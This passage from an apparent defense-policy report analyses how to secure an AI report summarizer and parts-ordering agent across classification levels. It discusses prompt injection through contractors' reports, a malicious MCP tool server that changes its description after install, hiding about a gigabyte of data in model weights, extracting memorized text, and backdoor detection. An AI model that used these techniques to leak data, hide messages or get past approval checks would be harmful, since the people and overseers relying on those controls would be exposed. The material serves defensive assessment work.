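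The command could narrow permissions by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads contractors' reports and cannot send anything outside. It passes the second only a catalogue part number and a quantity, and ordinary code checks that the part exists and the quantity is below a limit. A hidden instruction to email the readiness data cannot fit into those two fields. The test team can check this by trying to pass other content through them.

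This design makes the agent less useful. If a contractor suggests a substitute part that is not in the catalogue, the agent cannot order it. Each new task needs another permission and another round of tests, and links to systems outside the boundary may need agreements with those systems' owners. Staff will be tempted to grant broad access once instead, which is how the procurement agent in the guidance got its permissions.

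Permissions also have to stay narrow after approval. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which examines a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes a demonstration in which a malicious tool server got a user's software to reveal WhatsApp messages. The server gave a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. The command should therefore approve a particular version of each tool and block the tool if its code or description changes.

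The NSA also recommends running each tool in its own restricted environment, grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, and sending outbound traffic through a proxy that permits only listed addresses. Data can still leak through a listed address if outsiders can read what the agent posts there. In another NSA example, tools with blanket access to a user's GitHub account could copy code from private repositories into public ones.

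Human approval can catch mistakes that permissions cannot. The agent may be permitted to order brake pads, but a mechanic would notice that 400 is too many for twelve trucks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as before an agent sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. They want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent could exempt its own actions.

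If the agent proposes 300 actions a day and each takes a person a minute to check, approving them all would take five hours. If 280 of those actions only look up data or save drafts, the command could rely on permissions to control them and have a person check the other 20, which would take twenty minutes. Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the actual request and show the recipient and the full text. If the model wrote the description, a hidden instruction could make a harmful email look routine.

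It makes sense to set permissions first and require approval only for the few actions that leave the network or are hard to undo. If a task needs both wide access to readiness data and permission to write to outsiders, the command would do better to have the agent draft the message and a clerk send it from an ordinary email account.

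## Data flows between classification levels

The logistics command also wants a copy of the summarizer on the secret network. Suppose its planners use that network to store secret assessments of which units could deploy and when, and want to ask questions that draw on both those assessments and the maintenance reports. The reports are on the unclassified network and the model is on the internet, so both have to move up to the secret network, while nothing from the assessments may move down.

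### No reading up, no writing down

The rule that information may flow up but not down comes from a mathematical model that Bell and LaPadula began to publish in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). In the model, each object (a file) has a classification, and each subject (a user or program) has a clearance and a current level, which cannot exceed the clearance. One level dominates another if it is at least as high and includes all the other's compartments (restricted subject areas within a classification).

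A 1985 paper, McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, sets out the two main conditions, which come to the following, with ≥ meaning "dominates":

- Simple security: if a subject can read or write an object, then clearance(subject) ≥ classification(object).
- The *-property (or "star property"): if a subject can read an object, then level(subject) ≥ classification(object). If it can append to the object, which means adding to it without reading it, then classification(object) ≥ level(subject). If it can write to the object, which in this model includes reading it, the two are equal.

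Under the Bell-LaPadula model, nobody may read above their clearance, and a program working at one level may not write information to a lower level. The second rule, called the *-property, is needed because a planner with a secret clearance might unknowingly run a program that copies secret files to an unclassified folder. On the secret network, the inference server may read unclassified weights and add entries to a secret log, but it may not write to a folder that users of the unclassified network can open. The model exempts "trusted subjects" from the *-property. It also requires that a table of permissions allow each access.

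Bell and LaPadula also presented a "Basic Security Theorem", which some developers treated as a reason to trust systems built on the model. Under the theorem, a system stays secure if it starts out secure and no step breaks the conditions. McLean proved the same theorem for a reversed rule that would let a program copy secrets into a public document. The theorem therefore does not show that the conditions are right or that a real system meets them. The assessor has to check whether the system meets them, and this is difficult because the conditions protect only the files and programs that somebody has listed, while an AI application stores text in places its designers may have forgotten.

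### How a cross-domain solution enforces the rule

A cross-domain solution sits where two networks meet and blocks everything that its rules do not allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) explains the usual components. A maintenance report on its way up might pass through these steps:

1. The device accepts the file from an approved sender and ends the network connection there, so no traffic from the unclassified network reaches the secret one directly.
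2. It checks the file's type, size and origin against a list.
3. It takes the file apart, discards whatever the format does not allow, and builds a clean copy.
4. It compares the copy with a schema, a description of the structure that the file should have.
5. It sends the copy through a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction.

Transfers to a lower classification level use a separate path, with filters that mainly check for leaks. The device may read a classification field, search for forbidden words, or hold the file for a human reviewer. The directorate warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help and get worse as the volume grows.

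In the United States, an NSA office sets the filtering requirements and runs the security tests for cross-domain solutions, the products that transfer data between classification levels, according to CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre. One approved product connects two of DISA's software development environments, one at impact level 5 and the other at level 6, which can hold secret data. Previously, staff often had to burn files to CDs and carry them across, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization* (Mohseni, 2025). Vendors now promote the same kind of transfer for AI models. Everfox's marketing webinar *Tech Talk* covers bringing model files in the safetensors and GGUF formats into classified environments.

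### Why filters handle documents better than weights

The directorate says that confidence in a filter falls as the data becomes more complex, so it recommends allowing few data types. A message with a unit name, a date and three numbers is easy to check. A PDF is harder, but the filter can convert it to plain text that a reviewer can read.

A weights file has a simple structure that the filter can check, but the filter cannot determine whether the weights contain a backdoor or a memorized secret. For a safetensors file, it can confirm that the header matches the data, that each table of weights has the expected dimensions, and that nothing follows the last number.

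Rebuilding a file of model weights does not help much either. A filter can safely change a PDF's format because readers need only the words and pictures. If it rounds a model's weights, however, the model's answers may change, and the file will no longer match its approved hash. Even rewriting the header changes the file's hash, so the team should also record a hash for each table of weights to check that the weights themselves are unchanged.

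A model's weights can also hide large messages. In a model with 8 billion weights, someone could replace the last bit of each weight with one bit of a message and barely affect the answers. The message could be as large as 1 gigabyte, or about 400,000 pages of plain text at 2,500 characters a page. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* explains that complex files offer so many ways to hide data that a filter can only reduce how much gets through. Rounding the weights would destroy this message, but it probably would not remove text that the model had memorized in training.

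When a model moves up to the secret network, the command can avoid most of this difficulty because it already knows which file it approved. The filter only has to let that file through, and the team can confirm the hash on the secret side. An approved model might still have an undetected backdoor, which could mislead the planners but could leak data only if there were a path down. A newly trained model moving down has no approved hash to compare, so the safest course is to have no downward path that accepts weights.

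### Tracing the summarizer's data

The assessor can list every flow in the secret summarizer and check each one.

| Flow | Permitted route | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and updates | Up from the unclassified network | The hash matches on the secret side, and the file holds only numbers |
| Maintenance reports | Up from the unclassified network | The device rebuilds each file and rejects unexpected types |
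| Prompts | Within the secret network | No component sends them to an outside service |
| Retrieved passages | From the store to the model | Code checks the user's access before the model receives them, and each passage keeps its label |
| Answers | To the user who asked | Each one has a label, and any transfer down goes through human review |
| Logs | To a secret log collector | Every copy stays on the secret network, including backups and crash reports |
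| Cached data | In the server's memory and on its disks | The server separates users, and staff handle its drives as secret |
| User feedback | To a secret database | No export to developers includes comments or quoted answers |
| Fine-tuned weights | To a secret model store | They have a secret label, and no automatic job copies them to an unclassified store |

The device that rebuilds maintenance reports will not remove a hidden instruction written in ordinary words, because the text is valid. A contractor with no access to the secret network could still use a report to pass an instruction to the model there, so limits on the model's tools remain necessary.

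Logs and feedback are the easiest flows to miss, because technical staff have good reasons to send them out. When the inference server crashes, an administrator may want to send its developers a crash report, which can include the prompt the server was processing. A planner who rates an answer as poor may add that it left out twelve trucks in a particular battalion. If the developers work on the unclassified network, the command could send them only a weekly count of good and bad ratings.

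The team can test the whole trace at once by putting an invented unit name into a few reports on a copy of the secret system. It then uses the summarizer normally, crashes the server, submits feedback, and searches for the name in everything that leaves the network. Kressel and colleagues list a related control, SI-20 (tainting), which involves planting data that an organization can recognize if it leaks. Finding the name proves that a leak exists, but a clean search does not rule one out, because compressed or reworded text may not contain the name.

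### When exposure makes a model secret

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument that Kressel and colleagues make about changed and unchanged models runs:

1. A model can keep information from a query only in its weights.
2. If the weights are the same after the query as before, they contain nothing from it.
3. An unchanged model therefore cannot leak that information later.
4. If the weights have changed, they may contain the information, and someone may be able to extract it with the right queries.
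5. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, sensitive information must not flow to a lower level.
6. A changed model must therefore stay at the level of the information.

The first premise is true of the model but not of the application around it. An assessor can test the second by comparing hashes. The fourth is a precaution, since it requires only that extraction might be possible.

If the command fine-tunes the model on its secret assessments, the new weights become secret. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and save the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The original file still matches its hash and remains unclassified, but the adapter is secret, as is any model that combines the two.

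An application with conversation memory may save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. Classified information from one conversation can then appear in a later answer without any change to the model's weights, so an assessor who checked only the model's hash would miss this data flow. The notes need the same label and access rules as the conversations they came from.

Some companies build secure AI systems around retrieval stores. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems that keep classified documents in separate libraries and give the model only those that the user may see. Many also erase questions and answers when a session ends. With this design, the model's weights can stay unclassified, but everything in the store is classified, including its embeddings, the lists of numbers used to find related passages. In 2023, researchers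 at Cornell University recovered 92 percent of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings.

Distillation, training a new model on another model's answers, is the hardest case for the argument. Suppose the command fine-tunes a model on secret assessments, asks it thousands of unclassified questions, and trains a new model on the answers. The new model has never processed an assessment, but the answers came from a secret model and may contain what it learned, so the rule must classify them as secret too.

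Removing suspicious answers before training may not be enough. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and other organizations gave a model a preference for a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists acquired the same preference. The lists never mentioned the animal, so a reviewer who read every training example could not have detected the transfer. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model. The experiment did not show that a specific fact, such as a deployment date, can pass between models in this way.

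Read literally, the rule also covers changes unrelated to the secret data, because Kressel and colleagues apply it to a model that changes after exposure "through whatever process". If an administrator quantizes the weights on the secret network, the new file has a different hash, even though no assessment influenced it. The command can avoid this problem by quantizing the model on the unclassified network before moving it to the secret one.

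### How much training text models reproduce

Models can memorize some of their training text word for word. In 2022, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J the beginnings of passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the exact text. They estimated that it had memorized at least 1 percent of the data. The rate rose with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appeared in the data.

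More recent results vary widely between models. In January 2026, researchers at Stanford University reported that a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. They got only 4 percent from GPT-4.1.

These figures do not directly predict what would happen to the command's assessments. The internet contains many copies of Harry Potter, while a particular assessment might appear in the training data once. However, fine-tuning often goes through a small collection several times, and military documents repeat the same unit names and phrases.

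Even if a model can reproduce only a small share of its training data, it could expose many secret passages. Suppose the command trains on 5,000 secret documents of 20,000 tokens each, or 2 million passages of 50 tokens. If the model can reproduce 0.1 percent of them, an attacker could extract up to 2,000 passages. The attacker would need suitable prompts, but many of the documents start with the same standard wording, which could be used as a prompt.

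### Is the rule stricter than the risk?

The rule gives a model trained briefly on one secret page the same classification as a model trained on the whole archive. A fine-tuned model may have learned little more than how the command formats its summaries. Keeping it classified as secret deprives users on unclassified networks of a better tool, and the command may have to train another model for them.

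The command could try to show that a particular model is safe to release by having testers attempt to extract secrets from it. Even if they fail, other prompts might succeed. The command could also use differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit the influence of any one document. Its mathematical guarantee applies only to individual documents, so if forty assessments mention the same shortage of engines, the model can learn about the shortage without depending much on any one of them.

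The Bell-LaPadula model allows the command to relabel the weights because it does not include the tranquility principle, which bans changing the level of an object in use (McLean, 1987). A complete ban would be too confining in practice, but the model does not specify when a lower label would be justified. An official with authority to declassify the weights would have to decide that without being able to read them.

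The strict rule is therefore reasonable for now, particularly because the command can avoid many of its drawbacks. It can fine-tune the model on unclassified reports, move the model to the more highly classified network, and keep secret documents in a retrieval store there. The planners lose whatever the model would have learned from training on the assessments themselves. However, both networks can use the same weights, and the command can delete a secret document from the store, whereas it cannot reliably remove one that a model has memorized.

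In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the department was preparing to let AI companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until then, models had been able to read such data but not learn from it. The department would own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. It planned to try unclassified data first. Officials were also describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models by September, according to Vincent. An assessor who receives such a model should ask which data was used to tune it, because that determines where the weights may go.

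### What the published rules require

The DoD tailoring guide does not discuss classification differences, except to state that AI systems for missions involving Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence, must follow existing department and intelligence-community policies. It therefore does not say whether fine-tuning a model on secret data makes its weights secret. A MITRE paper by Kressel and colleagues does answer this question, but it is not government policy.

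The guide calls for cybersecurity staff, data scientists, data owners and classification authorities to discuss the risks of combining information. It recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, in case the system needs a higher category. The authorizing official makes that decision. When a command retires an AI system, it has to deal with the weights, test results and containers as well as the disks.

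Executive Order 13526, the general order on classified information, predates these models but covers some of what they do. It requires people who summarize classified documents to carry the source markings over to the new text. It does not mention summaries written by software, so the planner who uses such a summary should be responsible for its marking.

### When unclassified facts add up to a secret

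Under the same order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that merits classification and that no single item reveals. This is called classification by compilation, or aggregation. For example, a report that one truck needs a gearbox is unclassified, but a table of every unit's broken vehicles, with repair dates, could show that a brigade will be unable to deploy in June.

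This is a problem for the summarizer on the unclassified network as well. Normally, a combined text takes the highest label of its sources:

label(answer) = max(label(source 1), …, label(source n))

Combining information from several sources can produce a summary that belongs at a higher classification level than any of them. An AI summarizer could therefore create secret information on a network that is not authorized to hold it, even if every source was labeled correctly and every user had permission to read the sources. A cross-domain solution would not detect this, because no information has crossed from one network to another.

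Staff could always have compiled such a table by hand, but it might have taken days, and an experienced officer might have recognized the danger. The summarizer can compile it in seconds. The command could limit how many units one question may cover, although a user could ask about each unit separately and combine the answers. It could also have the application check for combinations that a classification authority has listed in advance, such as vehicle readiness by brigade and month, but this would miss combinations that nobody had thought of.

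To test the application, the assessor and a classification authority can write twenty questions whose true answers would be secret by compilation. They should put these questions to an isolated copy filled with invented reports, so that the test does not produce secret information. If the application answers, the command has to restrict it further or move it to the secret network.

### Labels lost in retrieval

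Classified documents usually have a marking at the top and bottom of each page and another at the start of each paragraph. A retrieval store splits documents into passages, and a split mid-paragraph separates the second part from its marking. The model then paraphrases and combines several passages. It may drop the markings, copy the wrong one, or write a plausible marking that no source supports.

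Ordinary code, not the model, should handle classification labels. When a document enters the store, the code saves each passage's label in a separate field that the model cannot edit. When the application retrieves passages, the code removes those that the user is not allowed to see and gives the answer the highest label among the rest. It has to count every passage that the model received when choosing this label, because the model can use a passage without citing it.

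Giving each answer the highest classification of any passage the model receives tends to label answers too high. If the model receives nineteen unclassified passages and one secret one, the answer is labeled secret even if it uses only the unclassified passages. Over time, most answers on the secret network could end up with a secret label, which would make it harder to share harmless ones with contractors. A trained person can review an answer and lower its label, but the application should not do so by itself.

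The method also depends on the original labels being correct. If 1 percent of passages have a label that is too low, an answer based on 20 randomly chosen passages has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of using at least one of them. Another passage will often raise the answer's label anyway, but if the mislabelled passage is the only secret one, the answer's label will be too low.

A pilot that the department ordered in October 2026 could improve these labels. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. A small deployment is due within six months. If the pilot succeeds, the system is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions.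 An earlier Air Force notice listed outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification as problems.

A single up-to-date reference would help the summarizer's team because their code could look up the current classification decision on a subject. But one mistake in the reference could put the wrong label on thousands of passages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Lawrence that AI might misclassify information faster than people do. He also warned that faster declassification could give an adversary more pieces of information to combine.

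### One model per level or one for several

The command could run a separate copy of the model on each network, or one copy that serves both. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the first approach multiple independent levels of security. This approach is standard in government because keeping the networks apart is simple. In the second approach, multi-level security, a single system holds information at all levels and uses labels to control who sees what.

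Sharing one model between the secret and unclassified networks would save hardware and spare the team from installing each update twice. But the inference server would read secret prompts and also write answers to users on the unclassified network. That breaks the *-property unless the server is a trusted subject, meaning the assessor trusts it never to let secret content into unclassified answers. Inference servers have had too many flaws, and share too much memory between users, to justify that trust. The alternative is to filter every answer before it reaches the unclassified network, but a filter cannot reliably recognize a secret that the model has reworded.

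*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* describes multi-level systems as complex and very hard to verify. When the directorate last updated the document in 2021, it knew of no authorized multi-level systems in Australia.

Separate copies of a model need less additional assessment if their weights are identical, because the command can reuse much of the evidence about the model, although it still needs to assess each host. Products may also reach the networks at different times. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. That approval does not cover the secret network.

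Planners who need both copies could use an access solution, which shows a window from the unclassified network on a secret workstation without transferring files. The directorate notes that users may type into the wrong window. Pasting a secret paragraph into the unclassified summarizer would put it in that system's logs and caches, so the command should disable pasting between the windows.

Retrieval filters make more sense within one classification level than between levels. Everyone on the secret network has a secret clearance, but not everyone needs to see every assessment. If a filter fails, the document reaches someone who is cleared to read it but doesn't need to. That is serious, but much less serious than a leak to the unclassified network. The command can therefore run one copy per network and use filters to separate the offices on each.

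These filters work only if the secrets stay in the store. If the command fine-tuned the secret copy on every office's assessments, any user might be able to extract another office's information from the weights, and the retrieval filter would not stop them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares data for AI, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window".

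## The shortage of assessors trained in machine learning

Many of the checks on the summarizer require someone to judge whether a clean backdoor scan, a series of failed attacks or a vendor's report supports what the security plan claims. No tool can make that judgement for the command, and the department appears to be short of people who can. The skill is different from building models, which a good assessor may never have done. An engineer who can train a summarizer may never have thought about how an enemy would get around its tests.

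### Judging evidence about a model

Suppose a contractor tests the summarizer with 1,000 malicious reports and uses a second language model to decide which attacks worked. The second model counts 10 successes, so the contractor reports a success rate of 1 percent. An assessor who knows that such graders make mistakes asks for 100 of the 990 supposed failures, chosen at random, and finds that 5 of them were successful attacks. If the rest are similar, the true rate is:

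(10 + 0.05 × 990) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 6 percent.

Because the sample is small, the rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent. The assessor had to know that the count came from a fallible grader and how to check it, but wrote no code and did not need to know how the model was trained.

Other claims in a package call for similar questions.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What a trained assessor would ask |
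|---|---|---|
| The filter stops malicious instructions | It caught 98 percent of a public collection of attacks | Did its makers train it on the same collection? |
| The model has no backdoor | A detector raised no alarm | Does the detector find a backdoor that the team plants in a copy of the model? |
| The model resists manipulation | The developer tested the original weights | Will the command run those weights or a quantized copy? |
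| The update is as safe as the old version | Both versions passed the same tests | Did anyone write new attacks for the new version? |

An assessor can check a detector by planting a backdoor in a model and seeing whether the detector finds it, a test that laboratory scientists call a positive control. Without one, an assessor who finds no backdoor cannot tell whether the model is clean or the detector does not work on that kind of model.

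### What the department requires of an assessor

The Department of Defense sets its qualification rules for cyber staff in Manual 8140.03, issued in February 2023. Each post carries a code for a work role. To qualify for a role, a person needs an approved course, degree or certificate and must then demonstrate the work on the job. After that, they need at least 20 hours of further training a year. Cybersecurity staff, including assessors, had until February 2025 to complete the course, degree or certificate and until February 2026 to demonstrate the work.

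The department's workforce framework does not mention machine learning in its description of a security control assessor. The certificates the department approved for the role in 2023 covered security, auditing and risk in general, so someone could qualify without having read a test report on a model.

The framework assigns AI testing to the AI test and evaluation specialist, a separate role from the assessor's. The specialist checks whether an AI system is robust, secure and trustworthy, and reports the results to leaders. A specialist could join the assessor's team, or a service could require one person to qualify for both roles, since a post can carry more than one code. But in a small command, the only person with the AI qualification may be a data scientist who helped build the application, and an assessor can't treat that person's opinion as independent.

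### How strong is the evidence for a shortage?

Most of the evidence concerns cyber staff in general. In 2023, officials said the department had a cyber workforce of about 225,000 people and tens of thousands of vacancies. Those vacancies include jobs for network technicians and help-desk staff, so the total is a poor measure of how many assessors are missing.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, has warned in several annual reports that demand for cyber red teams exceeds their capacity. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's government staff from 94 to 46. This reduced the expertise available to the department but did not directly affect the command's assessment, because the office oversees the testing of major programs and would probably never review the summarizer.

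The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, came closest to addressing AI skills when it reported in December 2023 that the Department of Defense had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. The department therefore could not properly assess the size of that workforce or forecast its needs. In September 2025, the GAO counted about 500 organizations with roles in the department's cyberspace operations and found that some of their work might overlap. Some of the staff shortage may therefore come from several offices doing the same work.

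These figures don't include the number of security control assessors, how many of their posts are vacant, or the share of assessors who can judge evidence about a model. The shortage of machine-learning skill is an inference from the department's quick adoption of models and its qualification rules, which do not require assessors to learn how to judge them. That is good reason to expect a shortage, but it doesn't show how large it is.

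A vacancy rate would not measure whether assessors understand machine learning. An office with four of its ten assessor posts vacant needs to hire people, but an office with all ten filled needs training or outside help if nobody there understands a backdoor test. Hiring more assessors under the present rules might not help the second office, because the new assessors might not be able to judge the test either.

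### Must every assessor understand machine learning?

The case for requiring it can be set out as follows:

1. The authorizing official relies on the assessor to report whether an application's protections work.
2. For an AI application, part of the evidence is about how the model behaves.
3. That evidence supports a security claim only under certain conditions, such as that the testers attacked the version the command will run.
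4. Only someone who understands machine learning can tell whether those conditions hold.
5. Therefore an assessor who lacks this understanding cannot properly report whether the protections work.
6. Therefore every assessor of an AI application must understand machine learning.

The Risk Management Framework makes the first premise true, and the examples above support the third. How much the second matters depends on the application's design. An assessor can test the limits on the summarizer's tools without knowing anything about the model, so a command with few machine learning specialists has an extra reason to restrict those tools.

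The fourth premise is too strong. A conventional assessor can compare two hashes and discover that the testers used a different file from the one on the server. A statistician could point out that 300 variations of ten attacks are not 300 independent attempts. But an assessor needs some knowledge of machine learning to suspect that quantizing a model might weaken its resistance to attack, or that a filter's makers trained it on the attacks used to test it.

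The last step does not follow either, because assessors usually work in teams and can ask for help. The argument supports a narrower requirement, which is that someone who understands machine learning and did not build the application must examine the evidence about the model. The lead assessor also needs enough training to know when to call that person. For example, a lead assessor who does not realize that a language model graded the attacks has no reason to ask about the grader.

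### Managing with few specialists

MITRE's interview questions let teams keep their existing processes, require few resources, and work even in an office with no specialist. They would probably prevent the worst omissions, such as never asking where a model came from, but they don't help assessors much in judging the answers. A question set could help more if each question came with a good answer, a bad answer that sounds good, and an explanation of the difference. Specialists would have to write these, but only once for each question.

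Another option is to put the specialists in a central team that examines each model for everyone. The Assess Only route suits this arrangement because it lets one command reuse another's evidence. The department could also look to the National Security Agency's AI Security Center for expertise. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that the previous year's defense act gave the center a basis in law. The 2026 act directs it to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

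A central team would know the model but not the details of the summarizer, such as that the command's retrieval store contains reports written by contractors or that one of the tools can save files. The local assessor still has to examine those. Centralizing also makes mistakes more serious, because a backdoor the team misses could reach every command that relies on its report.

Automated tests help most when a model changes often. A command can use them to rerun the same thousand attacks overnight on each new version, which no human team could do. Somebody still has to choose the attacks, notice when they have become outdated and check the grader. Automation means fewer people need this skill, but each of them matters more because a mistake in the test set affects every result.

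The command could also have a strong language model read the evidence and suggest what is missing. Its suggestions might well have included a question about the quantized copy. But an assessor who cannot judge the evidence may be unable to judge the model's criticism of it. Test reports also quote malicious instructions, which could influence the model reading them, so the assessor should check any finding the model writes.

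Vendors have more people who understand their models than the department is ever likely to have, and relying on their tests would save the most work. But vendors also want the sale, and they choose which tests to report. They usually run those tests on their own configuration, without the command's documents, tools or users. The command can make vendors' results more useful by asking for all the attack attempts, including those that succeeded, and rerunning a random sample on its own system. If its results clearly differ from the vendor's, the assessor should find out why before relying on the rest.

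The central team could reasonably examine the model, starting from the vendor's results, and maintain the automated tests for updates, while the local assessor concentrates on permissions, data and tools. This division leaves out the interaction between model and application, such as what the model does when a contractor's report contains an instruction to save a file. The local team can run that test, but a specialist should help design it.

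### Training and a central team in the 2026 defense act

Congress dealt with training in one sentence, recorded in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515 ("Incorporation of artificial intelligence considerations into cybersecurity training")* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The sentence requires the department to add material on AI's particular cybersecurity problems to its mandatory cybersecurity training by December 18, 2026, a year after the act became law.

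This training is for all service members and the department's civilian employees. It could teach the clerks not to paste secret text into the unclassified summarizer, and might lead one to report a strange answer. It is unlikely to teach an assessor how to check a test of a backdoor detector, and the section sets no separate requirement for assessors. Staff may also see the new material less often than Congress expected, because Hegseth told the services in September 2025 to require cybersecurity training less often.

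Section 1533 comes closer to the central team described above. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes a team led by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Its members represent the chief information officers and chief AI officers of the services, combatant commands and Joint Staff, along with the officials in charge of research and acquisition. The act does not name the Pentagon's test office as a member, although the Secretary may add other parts of the department.

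| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on AI in particular fields, such as business systems |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the standard assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it |
| June 30, 2030 | Choose a successor to the team |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team |

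Several of the team's duties could save assessors work. The team has to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a summarizer that only returns text might need less testing than an agent that orders parts. It must also write procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments. If another agency had already tested the command's model, the assessor could start from those results and add only the tests that the maintenance reports and the tools require.

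Under the act, a major AI system must have at least 500 users in the department a year and support military operations or the department's other functions. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would cause serious harm. If the summarizer has 300 users, it falls outside the definition, however sensitive its reports are. The team's general guidelines could still apply to it, but the 2028 deadline would not.

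The section also does not specify who will carry out the assessments. A committee of senior representatives can write a framework but cannot test dozens of systems itself. Unless the department finds people to do that work, the new framework could add to the workload of its few specialists.

Kraus suggests that the department might apply the assessment framework with less attention to safety than its wording implies, because its AI strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and sets up a board to remove whatever slows adoption. But he finds that the Pentagon and Congress largely agree on cybersecurity, citing sections 1512 and 1513. The department may therefore apply the security parts of the framework more fully than the parts on ethics.

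### The House proposal to deploy models within 30 days

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a faster schedule for deploying AI as part of the following year's defense act. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" to make AI systems available on the department's central AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The proposal is also numbered section 1512, but it is separate from the cybersecurity provision with that number in the 2026 act.

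The 30 days are a goal, and under the proposal officials would not have to approve a model when the time runs out. The framework would have to include adversarial testing and supply-chain reviews, and comply with the department's existing test rules. To save time, it would reuse earlier authorization evidence, let systems inherit protections from the platform that hosts them, and monitor them continuously. A registry would track each system's versions, performance and security status.

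It would apply only to platforms that serve several parts of the department, so the command could still take longer over a model on its own servers. But if the summarizer used a model on a central platform, the command's staff might have to retest their summaries every time the platform changed versions.

The proposal would require the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update systems, and to report to Congress each year. It doesn't require a measure of how good the evaluations are, such as how many serious flaws were found after approval. An office that skipped a useful test would therefore look better in the annual figures. Another section would create a program for reporting and analyzing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Comparing the program's records with the earlier assessments could provide the missing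 measure.

The proposed 30-day goal would shorten the schedule, but nothing in that section provides for more assessors. The department could still pay for them in other ways.

*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the full House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. In both chambers, Democrats objected mainly to the war in Iran. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill, which made the defense bill harder to pass in the Senate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published on October 6, describes the two chambers as still reconciling their versions.

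The 30-day goal was still a proposal at that point. The subcommittee's wording may have changed before the House voted on the whole bill, and the final act could alter or drop it. Hegseth's January memorandum set a similar 30-day target, so the department may pursue the schedule even if Congress leaves it out.

### ChatGPT's route to GenAI.mil

ChatGPT took much longer than 30 days to reach military users. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that it was bringing the product to the department's AI portal, which serves about 3 million people. By mid-June, OpenAI expected it to appear in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It went live on August 31, after what Tucker describes as months of security testing.

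That was 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected in June. A queue for assessors may have caused the delay, but the dates are not evidence of one. Testers may instead have found flaws that took time to repair, the company may have needed longer to adapt its product to the portal, or contract terms may have held it up.

It is also not a fair measure of how long an update would take. Bringing in a new supplier involves work that doesn't have to be repeated for each version, such as connecting its service to the portal and agreeing who handles incidents. According to Vincent, the product started with chat, files, projects and customized versions of ChatGPT, and the department planned to add other features over time. A later feature that let the model change files, for instance, would need its own security tests even if the model stayed the same.

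The case shows how much faster the department would have to work if a first approval had to meet the 30-day goal. If a supplier released a new version every six weeks and approval took 203 days, four more versions would have come out before the first was approved. Reusing evidence would shorten later approvals, but only for the parts that had not changed.

### How many assessors would frequent updates need?

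The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an office is responsible for five models, each with an update every six weeks, and an assessor needs 15 working days to examine each update. The yearly workload is:

5 models × (52 ÷ 6) updates × 15 days ≈ 650 assessor-days.

An assessor has about 220 working days a year after holidays, leave and training, so the office needs three full-time assessors. They would have no time left for other applications.

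The total depends heavily on how the office divides the work.

| Arrangement | Assessor-days a year | Full-time assessors |
|---|---|---|
| One office gives every update the full 15 days | 650 | 3 |
| The same office gives two updates in three a shorter, 3-day check | 300 | 1.4 |
| Forty commands each give every update the full 15 days | 26,000 | 118 |
| A central team spends 15 days on each update, and each of forty commands spends 3 days on its own application | 5,850 | 27 |

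Sharing the work through a central team makes the largest difference. With forty commands, it would cut the number of assessors by more than three quarters, and only the team's three members would need deep knowledge of machine learning. The shorter check also saves a lot of work, but a specialist has to decide which updates are minor.

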